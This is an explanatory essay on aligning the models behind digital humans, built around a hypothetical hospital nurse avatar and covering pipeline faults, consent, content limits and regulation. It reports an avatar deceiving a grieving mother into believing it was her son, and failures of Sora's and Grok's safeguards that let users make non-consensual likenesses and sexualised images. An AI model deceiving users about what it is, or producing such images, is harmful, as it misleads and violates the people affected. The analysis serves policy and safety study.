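# Aligning the generative models behind digital humans and avatars

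## What a digital human is made of and what aligning it could mean

A digital human is a computer-generated figure that looks, sounds and behaves like a person. A person may control it, as an actor does in a film. In newer commercial systems, software controls it, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more) writes its words. An avatar is a digital human that represents a real person, a company or an invented character. Vendors sell avatars for customer service, training, teaching and reception work. DeepBrain AI claims more than 100 deployments, some on tablets in hospitals, in its press release *AI STUDIOS Launches Real-Time AI Avatar Agents for Enterprise Customer Experience* (2026).

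Making a realistic likeness used to be the hard part of building a digital human. In *How to Build Digital Humans?*, a survey of the three-dimensional branch of the field, Zielonka, Kirschstein and colleagues (2026) report that builders can now create highly realistic figures from very little input. They expect research to move towards avatars with reasoning and agency, which infer the context of a conversation and react to it. Once a figure acts without a human controlling it, somebody has to decide how it ought to act. Alignment means making a system's behaviour fit what the people affected by it want or may rightly demand.

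Suppose a hospital builds an avatar of one of its nurses, with her agreement. When patients are about to go home, it appears on a bedside tablet and explains their discharge instructions, including which medicines to take, when to change a dressing, and which symptoms mean they should come back. The avatar has the nurse's face and a copy of her voice, and it speaks English, Spanish and Arabic. The nurse speaks only English, so she cannot check what it tells patients in Spanish or Arabic.

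### One exchange, part by part

A patient going home on a blood thinner asks a nurse avatar whether she can take ibuprofen for pain. The avatar should say no, or at least not without asking her doctor, because taking both drugs raises the risk of bleeding. Several pieces of software process her question to produce the avatar's answer.

Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues (2026), in *AVTR-1*, describe such a system in unusual detail, since their company, Avaturn, released the model and the software that serves it. They also give a delay budget for one reply, but they measured only their own share of it and took the rest from published figures as an illustration. The faults in the last column below are also illustrations, not measurements.

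| Part | Delay (ms) | A fault it can produce alone |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone and inbound connection | 114 | Ward noise drowns a word |
| Speech recognition and detecting the end of the turn | 300 | "Fifteen" becomes "fifty" |
| Language model, up to its first output | 650 | A wrong dose in fluent prose |
| Collecting a full sentence | 20 | |
| Synthetic voice, up to its first sound | 120 | A garbled drug name |
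| Movement and picture, with scheduling | 454 | Lips out of step, altered skin tone |
| Links between the servers | 10 | |
| Outbound connection and loudspeaker | 89 | A gap in the sound |
| Total | 1,757 | |

Speech recognition has to transcribe the patient's words and detect when she has finished speaking. If she pauses to search for a word, the second half of her question may be lost. The language model then writes a reply from the transcript and any documents the hospital has loaded. DeepBrain AI promises that uploaded manuals and policy guides give an avatar "the precision of an experienced employee", but gives no error rate. A synthesiser reads the reply aloud in the nurse's voice.

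Some voice agents combine these three steps in a single speech-to-speech model, and AVTR-1 works with either kind. With a single model, the written reply is no longer the obvious place to check the words before the patient hears them.

The next component is the motion model, which in AVTR-1 takes two audio streams, the avatar's speech and the patient's. It outputs 42 numbers per video frame, three for head rotation and 39 for the brow, eyes and mouth. It works in chunks of five frames, or 200 milliseconds. A renderer applies these numbers to a single source photograph and pairs each frame with its 40 milliseconds of speech.

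Zielonka and colleagues write this last step as a function, I = A(C), in which an avatar A takes a control signal C (movement, camera position and sometimes lighting) and returns an image I. Two stages usually come before it. The system's builder trains a prior, a general model of how people look and move, on data from many people. Someone then combines the prior with material about one person to create an avatar. The prior supplies whatever that material leaves out. If the nurse gave the hospital one frontal portrait, her profile, her teeth and the creases in her forehead when she worries all come from a model of other people's faces. The hospital can't easily tell which parts of the likeness are hers.

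### Faults that appear only in combination

An avatar can say a correct sentence with the wrong facial expression. AVTR-1's motion model works from the sound of the reply without receiving its text, and it gets only about 200 milliseconds of sound beyond the chunk it is producing. When the avatar begins "Your scan shows", the model has to produce an expression before it receives the word that reveals whether the news is good or bad. The tone of the synthetic voice may indicate this earlier, if the synthesiser got the tone right.

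Jiang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *OmniHuman-1.5* that earlier video avatars in general follow the rhythm of the audio but miss its emotion and intent. They put two language models that also process images and sound in front of the video generator. The first infers the character's emotion, intent and surroundings, and the second writes a schedule of expressions and actions for the generator to follow. They acknowledge that this creates a new difficulty, because the sound, text and reference photograph all constrain the same movement and can conflict. *JoyStreamer* (2026), which presents a competing system, compares it with OmniHuman-1.5 and another commercial model on 96 curated cases and reports that both follow complex text instructions poorly, especially when a person handles an object. A competitor's test calls for some caution, but it suggests that a written plan doesn't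 guarantee the matching gesture.

Reacting to the user's face creates a different mismatch. The avatar in *Avatar Forcing* (Ki, Jang and colleagues, 2026) responds to the user's voice, expression and head movement in about half a second, and smiles when the user smiles. But people also smile out of embarrassment. If a patient grins awkwardly while mentioning that she has coughed up blood, the avatar might correctly tell her to get help at once while grinning back at her, even though every component is working as designed.

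While the patient talks, AVTR-1 sends her voice separately to the voice agent, which prepares a reply, and to the motion model, which animates a listening face. The avatar's nods therefore don't depend on comprehension, and it can nod warmly at a sentence that the speech recogniser has transcribed incorrectly.

The usual measures don't show that such a face is responding to the speaker. Kravtsov and colleagues compared three systems that receive the other person's audio with four that don't, using 184 recorded speaker-listener pairs. Systems without the audio ranked first and second on six of the eight standard listening measures. The team therefore devised a stricter measure. It predicts the listener's movement from the listener's own past and the speaker's movement, then predicts it again with the speaker's speech added, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two prediction errors.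 It then subtracts the average gain that remains when the speaker's signals are shifted to the wrong time. A listener who ignores speech should score about zero.

Recorded humans scored 0.72 on this scale and AVTR-1 scored 0.57, both in ten-thousandths of a natural-log unit. For all four systems without the speaker's audio, the uncertainty range included zero. Even the human score is tiny. A positive score shows only that speech helps predict movement, so a listener who nods at the wrong things could also get one.

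After an interruption, the language model's record of the conversation can differ from what the avatar said. If the patient interrupts, the avatar keeps speaking for 305 to 505 milliseconds after the voice agent signals a stop. AVTR-1 then reports how much of the reply was played, so that the voice agent can delete the unheard remainder from its record. If a deployment ignores that report, the record may contain a warning about bleeding that the patient never heard, and the model may not repeat it.

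There is little time to catch any of this. The source behind the voice figures in the table sets a target of 1,500 milliseconds for a spoken reply, and the exchange already takes 1,293 without video, which leaves 207 for the avatar. Kravtsov and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants an avatar within the target must cut any excess time from the voice agent. A hospital would want to add a check on drug advice there, which would take more time.

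### Where the movement comes from

AVTR-1 generates movement with a flow model, and other systems generate the entire video with a flow or diffusion model. Both kinds of model turn random noise into data step by step. Training a flow model for movement blends a piece of recorded movement m with a random noise sample ε: m_t = (1 − t)ε + t·m. The blend ranges from pure noise at t = 0 to the recording at t = 1. The network receives the blend, t and the audio, and learns to predict the direction from noise to data, m − ε. To generate new movement, the system starts from fresh noise and takes a series of steps in the predicted direction. Training a diffusion model similarly adds noise to real examples on a fixed schedule, and the network learns to remove it. Taking fewer steps makes generation faster. The system in *EmbodiedHead* (2026) needs four steps and reaches 59 frames a second on a single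 graphics processor.

Such a model learns its habits, including when to smile, from examples rather than from explicit rules in its code. Ki and colleagues observe that people in the available listening footage tend to sit stiffly, so models trained on it generate stiff listeners. AVTR-1 learned from 926 hours of conversation in 1,472 videos, which human annotators selected from 34,219 candidates. Avaturn has not released that corpus, so outsiders cannot check whose mannerisms the avatar learned. Different noise also produces different movement for the same sentence, so a tester who sees the nurse avatar deliver a warning gravely has seen only one of its possible deliveries.

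### What current systems can do

In September 2026 Google gave its conversational model a face, which Chang and Zheng (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar*, describe as a near real-time visual presence. SMARTmania's *Náklad 8 Kč za minutu?*, a Czech news report, adds practical details. A business can have a custom avatar made from one good photograph and a voice sample. The system also processes what the customer shows to the camera and can keep talking while it queries a booking system. A minute of talking video costs about 37 US cents, with sound and inputs charged separately. Google limits custom faces to customers it has vetted, makes them responsible for getting the consent of the person depicted, and puts an invisible watermark in the output. Google claims support for 97 languages, but its technical documentation lists 24 language variants, so a hospital with Arabic-speaking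 patients would need to check whether their language is supported.

Smaller firms offer much the same. HeyGen (2026) makes an avatar of a person from as little as 30 seconds of video and fits its gestures to the script. The company reports that 84% of participants in its own test found the avatar as realistic as the recorded person. EmbodyMe's *DigiSelf Launches World’s Fastest Real-Time AI Avatars, Bringing Conversations Off the Cloud* (2026) reports a median wait of 1.17 seconds for a spoken answer in the company's own benchmark, compared with 1.94 seconds for the next-fastest service. EmbodyMe's avatars can also run offline on the customer's hardware, which protects patients' data and means the vendor cannot see what the avatar is doing.

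Research systems differ in how they produce voice and face. The lecturing avatar in *ALIVE* (2025) handles them separately: it synthesises the speech, then animates a talking head to match. It also cuts long answers into sentence-sized clips so that playback can start sooner. *OmniTalker* (2025) generates speech and video together from text, which at least gives the voice and face a common source. Specialised hardware isn't always necessary, since AVTR-1 runs 1.24 times faster than real time on an RTX 4060 Ti, a graphics card for home computers.

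Speed claims need careful reading. In May, Avaturn (2026) advertised AVTR-1 as "sub-200ms end-to-end", but the company's paper four months later reported 1,757 milliseconds for the whole exchange. The two figures probably cover different parts of the pipeline, but only the longer one reflects how long a patient would wait.

The behaviour of digital humans is less developed than their appearance. Zielonka and colleagues say research on avatar agency is limited, largely because data is scarce and models are hard to train on several kinds of input at once. 3D avatar creation also lacks widely established benchmarks.

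### Two meanings of "alignment"

Engineers who write about "aligned" avatars often use the word narrowly. In its most literal sense, it refers to fit and has nothing to do with values. *Text-based Animatable 3D Avatars with Morphable Model Alignment* (2025), for example, measures whether a generated head sits properly on its underlying mesh and whether it matches the text prompt.

More often, "alignment" means tuning a model towards what people like. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) surveys this work for image generators. *Facial Expression Generation Aligned with Human Preference for Natural Dyadic Interaction* (2026) applies it to faces in conversation and describes the goal as output that better reflects human judgement. Ki and colleagues call the stiffness of their avatar an "alignment problem" and address it by training on pairs of movements. Each pair treats a recorded human reaction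 as better than the output of a model with no access to the user. In their evaluation, people preferred the result to the strongest competing system more than 80% of the time.

In the broad sense, alignment starts from the people a system affects. In *Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2023) treat alignment with human values as the foundation for every other goal of generative AI. They deny that there is one universal set of values to find, and they warn that there may be no solution without trade-offs. In their example, a system that generates cheap advertising art helps small businesses but may take income from the artists whose work went into it.

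"Preference tuning" is a better name for the narrow activity, and it leaves "alignment" free for the broad one. In the hospital, raters comparing clips might well favour a livelier nurse avatar, but their votes have no bearing on whether the nurse may withdraw permission to use her face when she changes jobs, or whether a patient has a right to know that no nurse is on the call. Preference tuning can still serve the broad aim. For example, if the hospital, its patients and the nurse agree that the avatar should look serious when it lists warning signs, it is one way to produce that expression.

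### Who has a claim

Four parties have a stake in how the nurse avatar behaves, though this is only a working grouping. Chen and colleagues count six kinds of stakeholder for generative AI in general, including the people whose data was used in training and the people who label that data.

The user is the patient. She needs correct instructions in a form she can follow, and she has given the least consent of anyone, because somebody handed her a tablet with the avatar on it. The depicted person is the one, living or dead, whose face, voice or manner the avatar copies. Here that is the nurse, whose reputation is tied to statements she never made.

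The deployer is the company or individual that puts the avatar in front of users, here the hospital. It wants to save staff time, avoid lawsuits and protect its image. Vendors appeal to this concern with image. MediaPost's *Google Launches Conversational Avatar* (2026) quotes Google's aim of giving companies "distinct visual identities to fit their brand". Third parties are everyone else the avatar affects, including the daughter who will manage the medicines at home, the interpreter who loses shifts, the strangers whose faces were used to train the prior, and anyone later deceived by a copy of the nurse. Zielonka and colleagues cite a case in Hong Kong in which fraudsters impersonated a senior executive on a video call and authorised large transfers.

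The deployer usually makes the choices because it pays for the system. A patient can complain, but an interpreter may never learn that anyone made a choice.

### Five aims, and how they collide

The demands of these parties fall under five aims. Each of the following examples from the invented hospital shows a conflict between two of these aims.

- Safety means that the avatar does no harm through what it says or shows. A patient asks it to leave out the frightening part. Her preference counts for something, but she still has to hear which symptoms should bring her back that night.
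- Cultural and ethnic fairness means working equally well for people of different languages, cultures and appearance, without caricature and without imposing one culture's norms on everybody. Suppose the avatar addresses an Arabic-speaking patient's son first, on the theory that her family would prefer it. The theory may hold for many families and insult this patient. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) makes the temptation concrete. Simple further training let text models put together the likely values of demographic combinations outside their training examples, and the same work reports fairness problems with the method.
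- Personalised alignment means fitting the system to one person's values or preferences, within limits that hold for everyone. A patient asks the avatar to remember that her sister may hear about her treatment. The next day a visitor at the bedside says she is the sister, and the stored preference has become a way in for an attacker.
- Emotional alignment means fitting the emotion an avatar shows, and the emotion it arouses, to the user's situation and to what the avatar really is. A calm, kind face soothes an anxious patient. It may also soothe her out of calling an ambulance, which puts it at odds with safety. *OmniTalker* lists emotional dependence among the risks of long contact with such figures.
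- Robustness to attack means that the other four hold up when somebody is trying to break them. The hospital could have the avatar refuse any request that the recogniser transcribes with low confidence, since garbled audio can hide an attack. If the recogniser does worse with some accents, the patients who speak with them will meet the most refusals, and fairness pays for security.

No single work appears to cover all five aims for avatars, though the literature is scattered enough that one may exist. The ethics chapter of Zielonka and colleagues covers misinformation, trust in visual evidence, identity theft, remote work and forgery detection. The ethics statement in *Avatar-Forever* (2026), which presents a system for long real-time avatar videos, recommends consent checks, labels, watermarks, provenance tracking and forgery detection. Both concentrate on forgery and deception. A licensed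 avatar of a nurse, made with her recorded consent and watermarked in every frame, would pass nearly all of those checks but could still smile at the patient who coughed up blood. Much of the evidence on that kind of behaviour comes from text chatbots and still images, and a finding about a chatbot's stated values may not hold when an avatar speaks the words.

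## Getting consent and setting limits on what the avatar may show and say

Before the hospital builds its avatar, it needs the nurse's permission and a list of things the avatar must never show or say. An avatar company and the makers of a video app and a chatbot all had software that produced convincing likenesses, but they ran into trouble over whom they asked for permission and what output they allowed.

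### Who is depicted, and what they agreed to

The hospital should start by listing everyone whose likeness goes into the avatar. The avatar might combine the nurse's face, the voice of a colleague who speaks Arabic and a third employee's gestures. Someone the avatar resembles may also have a claim. In *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a lawyer's guide for retailers to China's draft rules on digital humans, 黄 advises companies to get permission whenever an avatar is based on a particular person or looks very much like one. The permission should cover the person's face, voice and any name people would recognise them by.

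An existing contract isn't enough to establish consent. 黄 warns that a company with an endorsement deal can't assume it may also build, train and run a digital copy of the celebrity. The same caution should apply to the nurse's employment contract. She also faces pressure that a celebrity with an agent doesn't, because the request comes from her employer. Someone outside her chain of command should ask her, and she should know that she won't be penalized for refusing.

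黄 lists the terms a permission should cover. The table below adapts them to the nurse and adds scripts and languages, which matter more in a hospital than in a shop.

| Term | What the nurse might agree to |
|---|---|
| Likeness | Her face, voice and first name, but not her gestures |
| Place and channel | Bedside tablets in this hospital, no website or advertising |
| Purpose | Discharge instructions only |
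| Scripts | Text that a named clinician has approved, and answers that stay within it |
| Languages | English, Spanish and Arabic, once a bilingual clinician has checked each |
| Duration | Two years, or until she leaves her job |
| Further training | The vendor may not train other models on her recordings |
| Ownership | The hospital may not sell or lend the avatar |
| Afterwards | The hospital retires the avatar and deletes her photograph and voice sample |

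The scripts are the difficult part of getting consent. An actor who records an advertisement can read the lines first, but the nurse would be agreeing to sentences that a language model hasn't written yet. She has to agree to a range of subjects instead and rely on the hospital to keep the avatar within it. The hospital could at least show her a few dozen sample answers before she signs, including some bad ones. A permission for "any lawful purpose" would be simpler, but it would also let the hospital use her avatar to defend itself in a malpractice dispute.

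### Checking that the right person agreed

Sora, OpenAI's app for making short videos from text, had an unusually well-documented consent system. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) describes its "cameo" feature, which OpenAI later renamed "characters". People who wanted to appear in videos had to prove who they were by following a series of instructions, which made it harder to enrol somebody else. They could then let friends use their likeness, and Sora notified them when a friend did. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that people could revoke this access at any time and see every video containing their character, including other users' unpublished drafts.

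At launch, users could not start a video from a photograph with people in it. OpenAI had dropped this rule by the following March. According to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload pictures of family and friends after attesting that everyone shown had consented. The company put tighter content limits on these videos than on those made with characters, and even tighter limits on videos made from pictures of children or people who looked young.

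The attestation comes from the person who wants the video, and the person shown in it may know nothing about it. If the attestation is false, the company may have grounds to close the account, but requiring one won't stop a determined stalker. The tighter content limits help more because they restrict what someone who lies about consent can do with a photograph.

Companies that sell custom avatars to businesses, such as HeyGen and Synthesia, ask the person to record a statement of consent on camera, which they can compare with the footage for the avatar. Google leaves it to the customers it has vetted to get consent. For the nurse, a recorded statement is the better method because it links the permission to her face, although it can't show whether she understood the terms or felt free to refuse them.

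黄 points out that China's draft requires the individual's own separate consent for the use of sensitive personal information such as facial features and voice. A brand that usually deals with a performer's agency would therefore need a way to reach the performer directly. By the same logic, a hospital couldn't get the nurse's consent from her union or staffing firm.

### Withdrawal, closure and death

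The nurse should know how to withdraw her consent before she signs. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a law-firm commentary on the Chinese rules, that the draft would require a company to deregister an avatar once the person withdraws consent. 黄 sees a tension between the depicted person's right to withdraw and the company's need for permission it can rely on. The guide advises the parties to agree in advance how the company will delete the data and retire the avatar, and what will happen to old recordings and to the parameters of any model trained on them.

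What withdrawing consent can achieve depends on how the vendor built the avatar. AVTR-1, the system described earlier, animates a single source photograph, so deleting that photograph and the voice sample removes most of what makes the avatar hers. If the vendor has trained a model on her recordings, it cannot simply remove what the model learned from her, and the surest remedy is to retrain the model without her recordings. Withdrawal also cannot delete clips that patients have already saved on their phones. The hospital has a motive to make withdrawal difficult if its whole discharge service depends on one employee's face. Having a second avatar, of an invented nurse, would remove much of that motive.

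A vendor can also discontinue a product. On 24 March 2026, the day after OpenAI published its updated account of Sora's safeguards, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company was dropping Sora because it used a great deal of computing power and OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus. OpenAI gave similar reasons in a statement to CBS News (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*) and said that the team would move to robotics research. Neither explanation mentions the disputes over consent.

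OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 26 April 2026 as the end date for the app and 24 September for the interface that let other companies' software use the model. Users may export their videos before OpenAI permanently deletes their data. The deletion protects the people depicted, but only from copies on OpenAI's own servers. If someone's friend has exported a video of her, she loses the app where she could have found and deleted it. The hospital's contract with its vendor should specify who destroys the nurse's likeness if the vendor closes, and how the vendor will prove it.

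The permission should also cover what happens if the nurse dies. A sensible default is that the avatar stops, unless she has said otherwise and named someone to supervise it. Without this provision, a patient who knows the nurse has died could still get a cheerful reminder about dressings from her avatar.

### What to forbid, and where to enforce it

A company can enforce a limit by leaving material out of the training data, refusing a request, checking the result before anyone sees it, or having a person review it. OpenAI described using the last three for Sora. It said that automated checks covered the prompt, multiple frames of the generated video and a transcript of its speech. Other systems scanned everything in the public feed, and human reviewers concentrated on the most serious harms. OpenAI doesn't mention any limits on training data in its safety pages for Sora.

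China's draft rules forbid a broad range of content. China Daily's *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (2026) mentions sexual innuendo, violence, horror and discrimination. Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes* also reports a ban on using digital humans to get past face or voice recognition. The draft also forbids content that endangers national security or incites subversion of state power, so it protects the government as well as the people who use avatars or appear in them.

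The following list is a proposal for the hospital and its vendor. It puts each limit where it seems most likely to work.

| Forbidden content | Where to enforce it | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Training data, prompt and output | Euphemisms, or a copy of the photograph put into another company's tool |
| Anyone who hasn't agreed to appear | Check of uploaded pictures, then output | Lookalikes and soundalikes |
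| Sexual content involving children | All four points | Adults whom the user describes as children in later edits |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Prompt and output, including speech | Hints spread over several turns |
| Drug advice outside the approved text | Output, before the voice speaks it | A correct sentence with a reassuring smile |
| Insults to a group or mockery of the nurse | Output, then human review | Jokes that depend on local knowledge |
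| Passing an identity check | Customer vetting, then human review of reports | Clips that look entirely innocent |

Filtering the training data reduces what a model can do even if someone gets round the later checks. It does little to protect a particular person's likeness, because the likeness usually comes from a photograph uploaded after training, and a model can animate someone who wasn't in its training data. Somebody therefore has to check the photographs that users upload.

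A prompt check is fast and takes little computing power, but it covers only the request. Users can describe a celebrity without naming him, and an ordinary request can produce an indecent picture by accident. An output check catches some of these cases. It suited Sora, which made clips of about ten seconds, because the company could examine a whole clip before showing it. A live avatar starts talking before its reply is complete. Given the delays described earlier, the hospital can realistically check each sentence of text before the synthesiser reads it aloud, but will have to do its other checks on recordings. Human reviewers are too slow for a live conversation, but are more useful for complaints, samples of past conversations and cases where the software can't assess the context.

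The choice of generator limits what the avatar can show. AVTR-1 can move only a head and face, so a patient can't prompt it to change the nurse's clothes, whereas a general video model could show her doing almost anything. If the hospital needs only a talking face, it should buy a system that can produce nothing else. It should also keep the nurse's photograph secure.

The depicted person may want limits of her own. Sora's users could turn on a stricter setting that, according to OpenAI, restricted major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. The nurse might likewise insist that her avatar never tell a patient that a diagnosis is terminal. She could reasonably refuse to have her face used for this even if the statement were lawful and medically accurate.

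### Super Brain's avatar of a dead son

Super Brain is a Chinese company that makes avatars of the dead for grieving families. The Straits Times' *China seeks to rein in risks from AI ‘digital humans’*, a report from the news agency AFP, describes an avatar the company built for the family of a man who died in a car accident. It copied his speech and movements, and when his elderly mother talked to it on a video call, she believed it was her son. Zhang Zewei, who founded Super Brain, called this a "well-intentioned lie" and said the company always obtains consent from family members of the deceased. A clip of the call spread widely in April 2026, and a related hashtag drew more than 90 million views on the social network Weibo.

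As the user, the mother had a claim to know what she was talking to, but nobody told her during the call. A duty to label avatars addresses this failure. But the process had already gone wrong at the consent stage. As a parent, the mother was one of the son's closest relatives, but the plan could work only if nobody asked her, so the consent came from the relatives who wanted the avatar. Nothing in Zhang's account suggests that anyone knew what the son would have wanted.

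One can defend the family, who presumably feared what the news of her son's death would do to her. People told merciful lies like this long before avatars existed. But an interactive copy makes the lie much harder to end. She may ask when he is coming home, and the avatar has to answer. Each call then requires a new lie, and she makes plans that assume he is alive.

The service doesn't have to involve deception. Zhang Xinyu, 47, another of the company's customers, ordered an avatar of her father after he died of cancer, and she knows what it is. She told AFP that talking to it left her motivated again, though some of her friends worry that she will never move on. It remains unclear what her father would have wanted.

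### Sora's videos of the living and the dead

When OpenAI launched Sora's social app on 30 September 2025, it said it was taking measures to block depictions of public figures unless they had enrolled themselves. Within three weeks it was tightening its safeguards after two failures involving a dead man and a living one.

Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI called disrespectful. His daughter Bernice King objected, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had paused depictions of him. In a joint statement with King's estate, OpenAI said there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likeness is used. OpenAI said it would let authorised representatives and estate owners ask for a likeness to be excluded.

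Here the claim of the depicted person, and through him his family, failed at the first step because OpenAI had no procedure for establishing who could speak for a dead person before users started making the videos. The opt-out that followed only partly fixed this. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's site, argues that individuals and estates now have to search the internet for misuse and ask for its removal. The King estate could get the company's attention within days, but the family of a minor local politician would probably find it harder.

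The living man was the actor Bryan Cranston, whose likeness users generated without his agreement even though OpenAI's rule already required it. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that the company then strengthened its guardrails on voice and likeness and promised to deal quickly with complaints. In Cranston's case the rule was right, but the checks on prompts and outputs failed to enforce it. This problem is easier to solve than King's because better filters can fix it without anyone having to settle who owns a dead man's likeness.

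United Talent Agency, in a statement quoted by MPR News (2025), objected to any use of its clients' likeness or intellectual property without consent, credit or compensation. Blocking a likeness on request would meet only part of that demand, because it doesn't pay performers for past use.

### Grok's sexualised images

From late December 2025, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images. xAI restricted the feature in January 2026 after regulators in several countries objected.

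The depicted persons were the people in the photographs, and most had no dealings with Grok. The consent step failed to protect them because the system accepted photographs of strangers for editing. A woman who posts a holiday picture for people to look at hasn't agreed to let them edit it. The prompt and output checks also failed, since they should have stopped any request to undress a real person, whether or not the user claimed to have permission.

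Sora's original ban on photographs containing people would have prevented much of this abuse, but it would also have blocked harmless uses such as a grandmother's birthday video. Requiring users to attest that they have consent, as OpenAI later did, would have stopped almost none of it, because someone who wants to humiliate a colleague will also lie about consent. For sexual images, the sensible course is to refuse any request that involves an identifiable person. Adults who would consent to such images of themselves would lose that option, but a general-purpose tool cannot reliably tell whether a request comes from the person depicted or from a former partner.

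Removing the image afterwards is a weak remedy in a case like this, because the victim has to find it first and others may have copied it by then. The hospital faces a similar problem with the nurse's portrait, since her agreement with the hospital doesn't bind a patient who takes a screenshot and puts it into another company's image editor. Technical protection of portraits may help a little, and so may a promise that the hospital will deal with any complaint on her behalf.

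### Whether relatives can consent for the dead

Super Brain treats relatives' agreement as sufficient. In the King case, OpenAI at first treated that agreement as unnecessary, then let estates refuse. These positions assume different purposes for consent.

The case for letting relatives decide is partly practical. Someone has to decide for the dead, and relatives usually know best what the person was like. They also suffer when others abuse the likeness, as Bernice King did. The law often already gives them a role. For example, Article 994 of China's Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over harm to that person's name, image or reputation.

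But a right to object to abuse is different from a right to authorise a copy. A widow who can sue a newspaper for defaming her husband does not thereby gain the power to make him say new things. Relatives may also have interests of their own. At Super Brain, the relative who consents is often the customer, who is grieving and badly wants the avatar. A celebrity's heirs may want the income. Relatives also disagree or leave one another out, as the accident victim's family did.

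Free speech is a reason not to give families too much control. If descendants could veto every depiction of a historical figure, they could block satire and unflattering documentaries. MacRumors reports that OpenAI saw "strong free speech interests" in such depictions, even as it offered estates an opt-out. The argument is good for a film in which an actor plays Martin Luther King Jr., but weaker for a realistic video that viewers may mistake for a recording of him, because such a video can damage the historical record that the argument is supposed to protect.

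Whether relatives can consent to an avatar of someone who has died depends on whose interests consent protects. If it protects the dead person's wishes, relatives can only report those wishes, and without evidence of them the avatar should not be made. If it protects the memories and feelings of the living, relatives can consent, but every close relative has a say, so the family couldn't leave out the mother.

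A workable rule would let any close relative refuse and would require more evidence of the dead person's wishes as the audience grows. Zhang Xinyu's private conversations with her father's avatar harm hardly anyone, and it would be harsh to forbid them for lack of a signed form. Using his avatar to sell insurance should require permission he gave while alive. The nurse can avoid this dispute by writing her answer down now.

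### China's draft measures

On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures specifically for digital humans. A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, translates the definition of a digital virtual human as a virtual image in a non-physical world that simulates human appearance using computer graphics, digital image processing or AI. A real person or a computer may drive it, and it has features such as a voice, behaviour, the ability to interact or a personality. This definition covers both the nurse avatar and an invented cartoon presenter with a human shape.

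The draft divides responsibility among four kinds of actor. In the hospital's case, they would be roughly these:

- The technical supporter supplies the underlying technology, such as the motion model or the synthetic voice.
- The service provider offers the service for making or running avatars, and here that is the vendor.
- The service user produces or publishes information with an avatar. The hospital would probably fall here, as 黄 says most brands do, though a company that lets the public create avatars on its own site may count as a provider.
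- The distribution platform carries the result to an audience, as a social network would if the hospital posted clips there.

The draft places a striking amount of responsibility on the service user. 段 and colleagues say that users have the same duties as providers to disclose that the figure is artificial, review content and respond to emergencies. In the commentary *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, 陈 (2026), a law professor at Nankai University, summarises the principle as holding whoever actually controls the avatar ultimately responsible. An advertising-law article on Mondaq likewise interprets the draft as aimed at the whole commercial chain, including brands. The hospital could not excuse a dangerous answer by saying that the vendor had supplied the language model.

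Article 7 requires full notice and the person's separate consent before anyone uses sensitive personal information to model a digital human. 段 and colleagues add that the draft has rules on the personality interests of the dead and forbids defacing or ridiculing a person's likeness. The draft also protects well-known pen names, stage names and online names, which would help a streamer whose followers don't know her legal name.

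The draft gives children special protection by banning anyone from offering them virtual relatives, virtual romantic partners, or services that encourage overspending or harmful habits. Oddly, the ban on virtual relatives would apparently prevent a children's ward from comforting a homesick six-year-old with an avatar of her mother, even at the mother's request, though the regulator may well consider a recorded message sufficient.

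Providers would have to monitor risks, keep logs, combine automated checks with human review and run a complaints channel. If they found a significant risk, they would have to suspend the service and deregister the avatar. According to Mondaq, Article 24 sets out three levels of penalty:

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Warning, public criticism and an order to correct the fault |
| Serious, or the offender refuses to correct it | Suspension of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
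| Endangers life or health, with harmful consequences | Fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

These fines are small for an industry that the state news agency Xinhua valued at 4.1 billion yuan in 2024. A large company would worry more about the suspension. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows much larger fines than the draft does, and it could apply to a firm that cloned faces without consent.

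The measures do not appear to be final. Public comment closed on 6 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services*, lists their status as "processing consultation". On 5 August, 陈 was still calling for the government to bring them into force.

The draft measures are easily confused with China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026. According to 段 and colleagues, the draft concerns whose identity the software appears under, while the interim measures concern how software interacts with people over time, especially emotionally. The interim measures exempt services such as customer support that involve no continuing emotional relationship. A discharge avatar would probably fall outside the interim measures but under the draft, as well as under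 the ordinary rules for medical services.

### Narrower laws on intimate images, and Denmark's broader one

Western lawmakers have mostly started with sexual images. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The European Union has added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery to its AI Act, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026. Because the AI Act regulates the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, the ban can apply to a tool like Grok before anyone publishes an image. The American law mainly applies after publication, and its removal requirement depends on the victim finding the image.

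Denmark's government proposed a broader law in 2025. It would amend the Copyright Act to protect everyone against realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, sexual or not. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, and the law would still allow satire and parody.

If someone copied the nurse avatar to sell a fake cancer cure in a video without nudity, the American and European rules on intimate images would not help the woman whose likeness it uses, although fraud laws might. The Danish proposal would let her object to the imitation itself, and China's draft would treat the missing consent as a violation, but none of these laws would ensure that she learned of the video.

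## Training the face, voice and movement on human preferences

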